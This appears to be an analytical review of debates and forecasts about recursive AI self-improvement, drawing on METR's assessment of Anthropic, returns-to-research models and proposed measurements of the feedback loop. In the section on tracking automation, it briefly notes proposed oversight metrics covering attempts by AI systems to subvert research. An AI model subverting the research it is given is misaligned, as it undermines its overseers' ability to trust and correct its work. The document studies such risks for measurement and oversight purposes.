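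Their results depend on three main inputs: how much faster software progress becomes on the day of full automation, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. For r they use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

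To see how the inputs interact, suppose efficiency used to triple every year, full automation makes software progress eight times as fast, and λ is 0.6.

| r | Doublings of efficiency in the first year | Equivalent years of software progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 13 | 8 |
| 1.2 | 27 | 17 |

In the first row, progress slows throughout the year, but the laboratory still gets five years' worth of software improvements. The initial speed-up matters so much that the world could change very quickly without self-sustaining acceleration. The limit on software improvement matters more in the last row, where progress would stop in the eleventh month if software could improve only a millionfold, or 20 doublings.

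*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) revises some of these judgements in light of METR's assessment of Anthropic. It splits the feedback loop into three stages. The first, from better models to extra research labour, looked much stronger than Davidson had expected. Davidson learned less about the second, which concerns whether extra labour runs into a shortage of compute. A doubled pace of progress without faster growth in training compute counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but not against the view that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. The third stage, from research effort to better models, also looked somewhat stronger. Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but that "it could still go either way".

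The evidence on the last stage may be stronger than Davidson suggests. If Anthropic's index rose by 29 points in a year and training compute grew 3.5-fold, efficiency must have risen about 25-fold. With r equal to one, just holding that pace for the year would take 25 times as much research effort. The usual growth in staff and chips provides a factor of three, so AI would have to provide a factor of about eight. In the Redwood Research model, that would require researchers to become almost 50 times as productive within a year. With an r of 2.1, AI would have to provide a factor of only about 1.5, and researchers would have to become about twice as productive.

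So METR's result is hard to reconcile with an r of one. Either r is higher, which would lower the 15 per cent threshold, or the index overstates how much Anthropic's algorithms improved, though unusually fast growth in compute for experiments could also explain part of the gap.

### Forecasts before and after the assessment

In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) how likely it was that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. METR's later estimate for Anthropic, a doubling by October 2026, falls short of that threshold, but on a logarithmic scale it is over 60 per cent of the way to a tripling, little more than a year after the forecast. Both groups' forecasts therefore now look too low. Forecasts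 by people at the laboratories were much higher. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, changed its forecasts sharply after METR's report. Lifland and colleagues focus on the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. All of them now expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

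| Method | Includes further speed-up from automation? | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | No | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how automated its research is | No | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own uplift | No | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI in November 2026 | Yes | February 2027 |

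The first three methods assume no further acceleration and still give dates in 2027 or 2028. These forecasts therefore depend mainly on whether METR measured the recent pace correctly and whether the trends reflect real research ability, and much less on whether r exceeds one.

The February date deserves less weight. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 per cent chance. Keeping only the few runs that match the reported speed-up makes sense if the model is sound and its inputs were wrong, but those runs may be a poor guide to what happens next if the model itself is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the forecast moved later.

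### Does the doubling repeat?

Cotra draws the most dramatic conclusion from METR's report, that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, distinguishes this case from a one-time doubling of the pace, with which AI that surpasses people in every domain could arrive as early as 2028 or 2029. If the pace keeps rising to four and then eight times its old level, 2027 becomes increasingly plausible.

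Suppose superintelligence is six years away at the old pace. At a constant twofold pace, it takes three years. If the pace is twofold in the first year and fourfold in the second, it takes two years. If the pace instead doubles every six months, it takes about 16 months.

Cotra gives the main reason the doubling might not repeat. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI has to give researchers an ever larger uplift just to maintain the new pace. For the pace to double again, uplift must grow faster than the difficulty of research, which is the condition the calibrations try to test. METR found no sign that a major bottleneck would appear within a year, which makes an early slowdown slightly less likely, but Davidson notes that METR was not confident about this.

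In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the size of the uplift behind such extrapolations. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, the Redwood Research model implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98 per cent of its researchers, or 91 per cent of its compute for experiments, than give up its best models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's staff would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. The same calculation gives an uplift of about 1.3.

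This is a better question than asking people how many times faster they work, because it makes them think about what they would give up. But it compares the newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so the uplift over having no AI must be larger. The comparison between two models is closer to what the feedback loop depends on than a comparison with no AI would be. If the newest models scored ten points higher than GPT-5.2 (an assumed figure), each point would have raised researchers' productivity by about 2.6 per cent, far below every threshold in the table.

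### Is AI research like mathematics?

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He previously thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics, where it went from struggling with school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 without showing much ability to ask deep new questions.

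Patel argues that this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want new concepts, whereas AI laboratories mostly want methods that measurably improve their models, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Much progress also comes from persistence and from combining known ideas. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

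The analogy is weakest when it comes to checking answers. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but checking a new training method may take a large training run. Even with a clear score, the agents in Epoch AI's test fell far short of the human method. Newer models may well do better, as they did in mathematics, but they would still have to wait for the same experiments even if their reasoning became cheaper.

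*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) claims that AI research will compress as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year. Those models came out about six years apart, so overall progress would have to be about six times as fast. In the Redwood Research model, this takes roughly a 50-fold labour uplift if compute keeps growing at its usual rate. The required uplift would rise as ideas got harder to find. Full automation might supply that much labour, but the uplifts reported so far are far smaller.

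Patel also has to assume that AI that is good at AI research will become good at everything else. Tadepalli considers this the main point of disagreement about superintelligence and notes that METR's report has no evidence on it. People who expect slower progress think AI will need data from other fields that AI research cannot supply. Cindy Wu objects that most of the work is defining a good metric and building the data and practice environments for it.

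Patel replies that methods of learning carry over from one field to another. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, but it also works for text and images generally. On data, Patel cites a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the progress in pretraining than design did, and the data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. This is a good answer for pretraining, but it applies much less to skills such as running a business, where nobody has a large stock of text to filter and the results of a decision may take months to appear.

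## Which measurements would narrow the uncertainty

Companies and outside researchers could already measure much about the strength of the feedback loop, but nobody can yet test whether skill at AI research will carry over to running a business.

### Which unknowns matter most

Tadepalli used the 200,000 simulated draws to work out which input would be most useful to know. In each draw, a software intelligence explosion either occurs ($Y = 1$) or does not ($Y = 0$). The analysis calculates how much the variance of $Y$ would shrink, on average, if researchers learned one input $x_i$ exactly while the others stayed uncertain:

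$$S_i = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x_i)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

Suppose an explosion occurs in half of all draws, which gives a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it occurs in 80 per cent of the draws with fast efficiency progress and 20 per cent of those with slow progress, learning whether progress is fast or slow reduces the variance to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which removes 36 per cent of the uncertainty.

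| Input | Share of uncertainty removed by learning it |
|---|---|
| Rate of efficiency progress | 45% |
| Growth of research staff | 11% |
| How quickly longer time horizons automate the remaining work | 2% |
| Substitution between AI and human labour (σ) | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 1% |
| Growth of time horizons | 0% |
| Everything except efficiency progress, learned together | 24% |

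The remaining 31 per cent, after the 45 and 24 per cent, depends on how the factors combine. For example, a given growth rate of staff may be compatible with an explosion if efficiency improves quickly but not if it improves slowly.

Efficiency matters so much partly because its range is wide, from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. The efficiency condition is also close to its threshold, so moving within that range often changes the outcome. No explosion occurs in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurs in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Inputs that affect only the capability condition matter little because that condition usually holds. The efficiency range may be too narrow, because Tadepalli averaged the uncertainty within each of four estimates but did not add the disagreement between them. The lowest estimate, 9 per cent a year, is far below the range.

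A bigger problem with the ranking is that the model leaves out experimental compute, so the analysis cannot give any weight to how easily labour can replace experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) shows how much this could matter. If research cannot keep growing without more experimental compute, a fixed stock of chips rules out an explosion, however high r is. If σ between labour and compute is one and compute has two thirds of the weight, holding compute fixed cuts the return to research to a third of its measured value. The same cut would reduce Tadepalli's central efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.36, and fewer than one draw in forty would still meet the condition.

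The first priority is probably to measure how easily labour and experimental compute substitute for each other, because one possible result would settle the question whatever the other values are. Efficiency progress comes second. The effect of a better model on research effort matters most for judging whether the loop sustains itself today, but it ranks third because it is likely to change with every generation of models, so a single measurement would soon be out of date. Measuring time-horizon trends more precisely would add almost nothing.

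### Six measurements

Cunningham and colleagues published a list of the data they would most like to have. The table covers the main requests.

| Measurement | What it would show | Who could do it | Cost | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Developers; outsiders can only estimate | Very low | Does not separate better methods from better data |
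| Research spending on staff, experiments and inference | Growth of research effort and the weight of each input | Developers | Low | Misleading if companies spend their money badly |
| Efficiency at several scales | How much progress would survive if compute stopped growing | Universities at small scales, developers at large ones | Moderate to very high | Old methods may get less careful tuning than new ones |
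| Random access to a better model | How much extra capability adds to research effort | Developers | Moderate, since some teams get the model late | Teams share code and ideas |
| Random amounts of labour and compute | Whether labour can replace experiments | Developers, or outsiders using AI labour | High with people, moderate with AI | AI agents may run out of ideas |
| Survey of research managers | The same | Developers | Very low | Managers have never seen such large changes |

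Developers know how much compute they use to train their models, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that many stopped publishing the pretraining figure in 2024. Newer figures would let economists update their estimates of how fast efficiency grows and how steeply capability rises with compute. These figures would have to include later stages of training and the compute used to produce synthetic data. Figures for inference compute would also help.

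Measuring spending is also mostly a matter of accounting. Companies already separate wages from compute for their budgets and taxes, but they would need software to label each computing job by its purpose. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* showed that existing spending data cannot settle whether labour and compute are substitutes. That study assumed that experimental compute is always a third of training compute. Splitting spending by purpose would replace this assumption with data and show the share spent on inference for research.

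No company's accounts include the outside research it draws on. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a standard part of language models that owes much to work in computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the laboratories, so leaving it out overstates the growth of research effort and understates r.

To measure efficiency at several scales, a laboratory could train models with its current methods and with those of three years ago, at five sizes that each use ten times the compute of the one before. For each set of methods, the four smaller runs would together cost about 11 per cent as much as the largest, so the total cost depends almost entirely on how close the largest run is to the frontier. Training with each set of methods on both old and new data would also show how much of the progress came from data. If most of it came from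 data, Ho and Whitfill would become less confident in a software intelligence explosion.

Giving research teams access to a better model at random would come closest to measuring how much better models raise research productivity, which the feedback loop depends on. A developer could give a new model to half of its teams for two months while the others kept the old one, with the same chips and inference budget for everyone. If the new model scored four points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it would have to make teams about 85 per cent more productive to reach the threshold of 15 per cent per point. The 9 per cent estimate implies a gain of about 41 per cent. If output typically varies by a factor of 1.6 between similar teams, fifty teams in each group would be enough to distinguish between the two gains. Assigning whole teams and counting all their projects would avoid the problem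 METR had when developers kept the tasks that AI helped with most out of its study. It would still be hard to agree on how to compare the output of a pretraining team with that of a team working on inference.

### An experiment on labour and compute

Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. Because this is expensive with human researchers, they suggest using AI labour instead.

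Each team consists of copies of the same AI agent and has a week to reduce the compute needed to train a small language model to a fixed score. The organisers randomly assign each team an inference budget for labour and a chip budget for experiments. They then retrain every team's final method several times from new random starting points, so that a team cannot win by repeating a run until it gets lucky. The outcome is the number of times the team halved the training compute, counting fractions of a halving.

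The table gives each group's average gain as a multiple of the control group's, assuming that labour and experiments have equal weight and that sixteen times the research effort brings four times the gain (λ = 0.5).

| Group | Labour budget | Experiment budget | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 1 | Gain if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| More labour | $16,000 | $1,000 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.5 |
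| More experiments | $1,000 | $16,000 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| More of both | $16,000 | $16,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The test compares the gain from increasing both labour and experiments with the product of the gains from increasing each alone. If σ is one, the two are equal, at 4 in this example. A smaller product means labour and experiments are complements (1.9 at σ = 0.5), and a larger product means they are substitutes (6.3 at σ = 2). The test can be used without knowing λ or the weights, as long as σ is constant and multiplying both budgets by sixteen multiplies research effort by sixteen.

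Forty teams in each group should be enough to distinguish a σ of 0.5 or 2 from a σ of 1, if luck makes the gain vary by a factor of about 1.6 from team to team. An experiment of that size would cost about $2.7 million.

The organisers should then retrain a random sample of the methods with a hundred times as much compute. If the gains mostly survive, small experiments are informative and a fixed stock of chips can support a lot of research. If they mostly disappear, useful experiments have to grow with the models, and the low estimates of σ from spending data become more believable.

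The agents might run out of ideas within their reach, as in the apple-picking model. In that case, even the teams with more agents and more chips would do little better than the control group, and the experiment would not help estimate σ. Human teams could provide a partial check. Hiring sixteen times as many researchers is hardly practical, but the organisers could give human teams of equal size the two chip budgets and see how much the extra experiments help.

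*An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a LessWrong post, is much more pessimistic about near-term experiments than Ho and Whitfill are. It argues that these experiments would test models that cannot yet do all of AI research, so returns would diminish whether or not a later model could start an intelligence explosion. This is a good reason not to treat a disappointing result from AI agents as final. The objection applies less to the human teams or the larger training runs, which measure something about experiments rather than about the agents. Repeating the study with each new model would also show whether newer models get further before returns diminish.

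Ho and Whitfill worry instead that testing whether a method works at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, and very few organisations have that much.

### Asking managers

Surveys are the cheapest option. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. The same multiplication test applies to the answers.

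Doubling labour is probably too small a change for estimating σ. With equal weights, it raises research effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if σ is 2, and few managers could tell those apart. A tenfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 1.8 if σ is 0.5 and by 4.3 if σ is 2. Managers have less experience of tenfold changes, but even a rough estimate of the effect would narrow the range for σ more.

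All three parts of the question are necessary. In a LessWrong discussion of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a 2025 article, one commenter guessed that cutting compute fivefold while keeping the same researchers would make algorithmic progress about half as fast, which implies an exponent on compute of about 0.43. For fully automated research, the commenter guessed that progress would be 3.5 times slower because the AI researchers need chips too, which implies an exponent of 0.78. Both guesses assume that σ is one, so they can't be used to estimate it.

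The choice of question also matters in staff surveys. One commenter on a Redwood Research post argued that asking how much AI speeds up current work, or what fraction of the work AI does, is fairly useless because AI changes what work a company takes on. Another suggested that outsiders write the survey they want, since laboratories may not know what to ask.

### Tracking automation, and telling feedback from speed

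Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics that companies could track continuously. Some come from experiments and surveys. Others come from a company's operations, such as how researchers divide their time, how compute is split between uses, and what share of research spending goes to compute. About half concern human oversight, including defects in AI-written work, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and lists of what AI may do without approval.

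How researchers spend their time is a promising measure, because software could record it without relying on their own impressions of their productivity. A shift from writing code to reviewing AI's code would be good evidence of automation, though employees might object to the monitoring. Comparing inference for internal research with inference for customers would help distinguish automation from the company's general growth. Headcount is harder to interpret, because it could fall if AI replaces researchers or rise if AI makes each of them more valuable.

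Chan and colleagues warn that many of these metrics register automation only after it has happened. The metrics could also miss the most important change. If AI did everything except set the research direction, automating that last task might speed up progress enormously while barely changing the measurements.

Even perfect figures on automation would not show how strong the feedback is. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a number for that purpose, modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic:

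$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{h}.$$

Here $a$ is how strongly more capable AI could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment, and $h$ is how strongly a gain in capability lowers research productivity by making further progress harder. Suppose a small advance could raise productivity by 3 per cent, half of that gain reaches the next system, and rising difficulty lowers productivity by 1 per cent. Then $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.5. The effects of an advance grow from one development cycle to the next when $\mathcal{R}$ is above one, as it is here, and fade when it is below one.

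The baseline speed of research does not appear in the formula. More staff and chips bring each gain sooner, but they also use up the easier ideas sooner. Fast progress is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. In one of Burtsev's simulations, $\mathcal{R}$ never reaches one, yet feedback still brings a high level of capability forward from year 96 to year 74. (The parameters are illustrative, not estimates.)

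A loop that has barely crossed the threshold would be very hard to notice. Suppose $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.1, improvements take half a year to feed back, and rising difficulty alone would cut research productivity by about 40 per cent a year. By Burtsev's formula, the effect of an initial advance grows by only about 4 per cent a year, which no benchmark could detect.

Evaluators would instead have to follow improvements through several development cycles. The fraction χ looks the easiest to measure, since a laboratory could label the improvements its agents find and measure how much of the gain reaches the next released model. As a small example, the speedrun maintainer judged about 60 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's gain worth accepting. As Burtsev acknowledges, nobody has direct estimates of the three quantities for a real laboratory, so for now the formula is a guide to what to measure.

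It also suggests measuring more than one company. Each laboratory's advances help the others, so, as with linked research sectors, the group could be above the threshold even if every laboratory was below it. Data from inside a single company would not show this.

### Between publication and secrecy

Anthropic accepts that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside companies. Yet it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in the November assessment of Anthropic's pace of progress, to avoid speeding up other developers. That concern is reasonable for some of the data. Chan and colleagues rate the breakdown of compute as highly sensitive, since it shows rivals how much compute a company has and how productively the company uses it. They consider the compute share of research spending only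 moderately sensitive, and staff surveys hardly sensitive.

Companies could publish ratios and growth rates instead of totals. Elasticities are especially suitable because they do not reveal a budget, although a rival might still learn that extra chips had stopped helping.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could compile industry-wide averages from confidential reports. These averages would reveal less about each company, but they protect confidentiality less well when few companies report. If only two do, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own. Averages also discard the differences between companies that economists need to estimate σ.

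Companies could also let outsiders see the data and publish only their conclusions. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which is separate from the November assessment, the reviewers had a version of Anthropic's February risk report with five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. Readers of such a review have to trust the reviewer, but they don't have to rely on the company alone. These reviews could be more useful if the reviewer calculated agreed quantities, such as the growth of research effort or the inference share, by the same method at every company. That would also address Chan and colleagues' concern that companies might understate automation for fear of regulation.

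Outsiders could run the labour and compute experiment without disclosures from the laboratories by using public models and rented chips, as METR and Epoch AI have done in similar tests. However, they would lack access to the laboratories' newest internal models.
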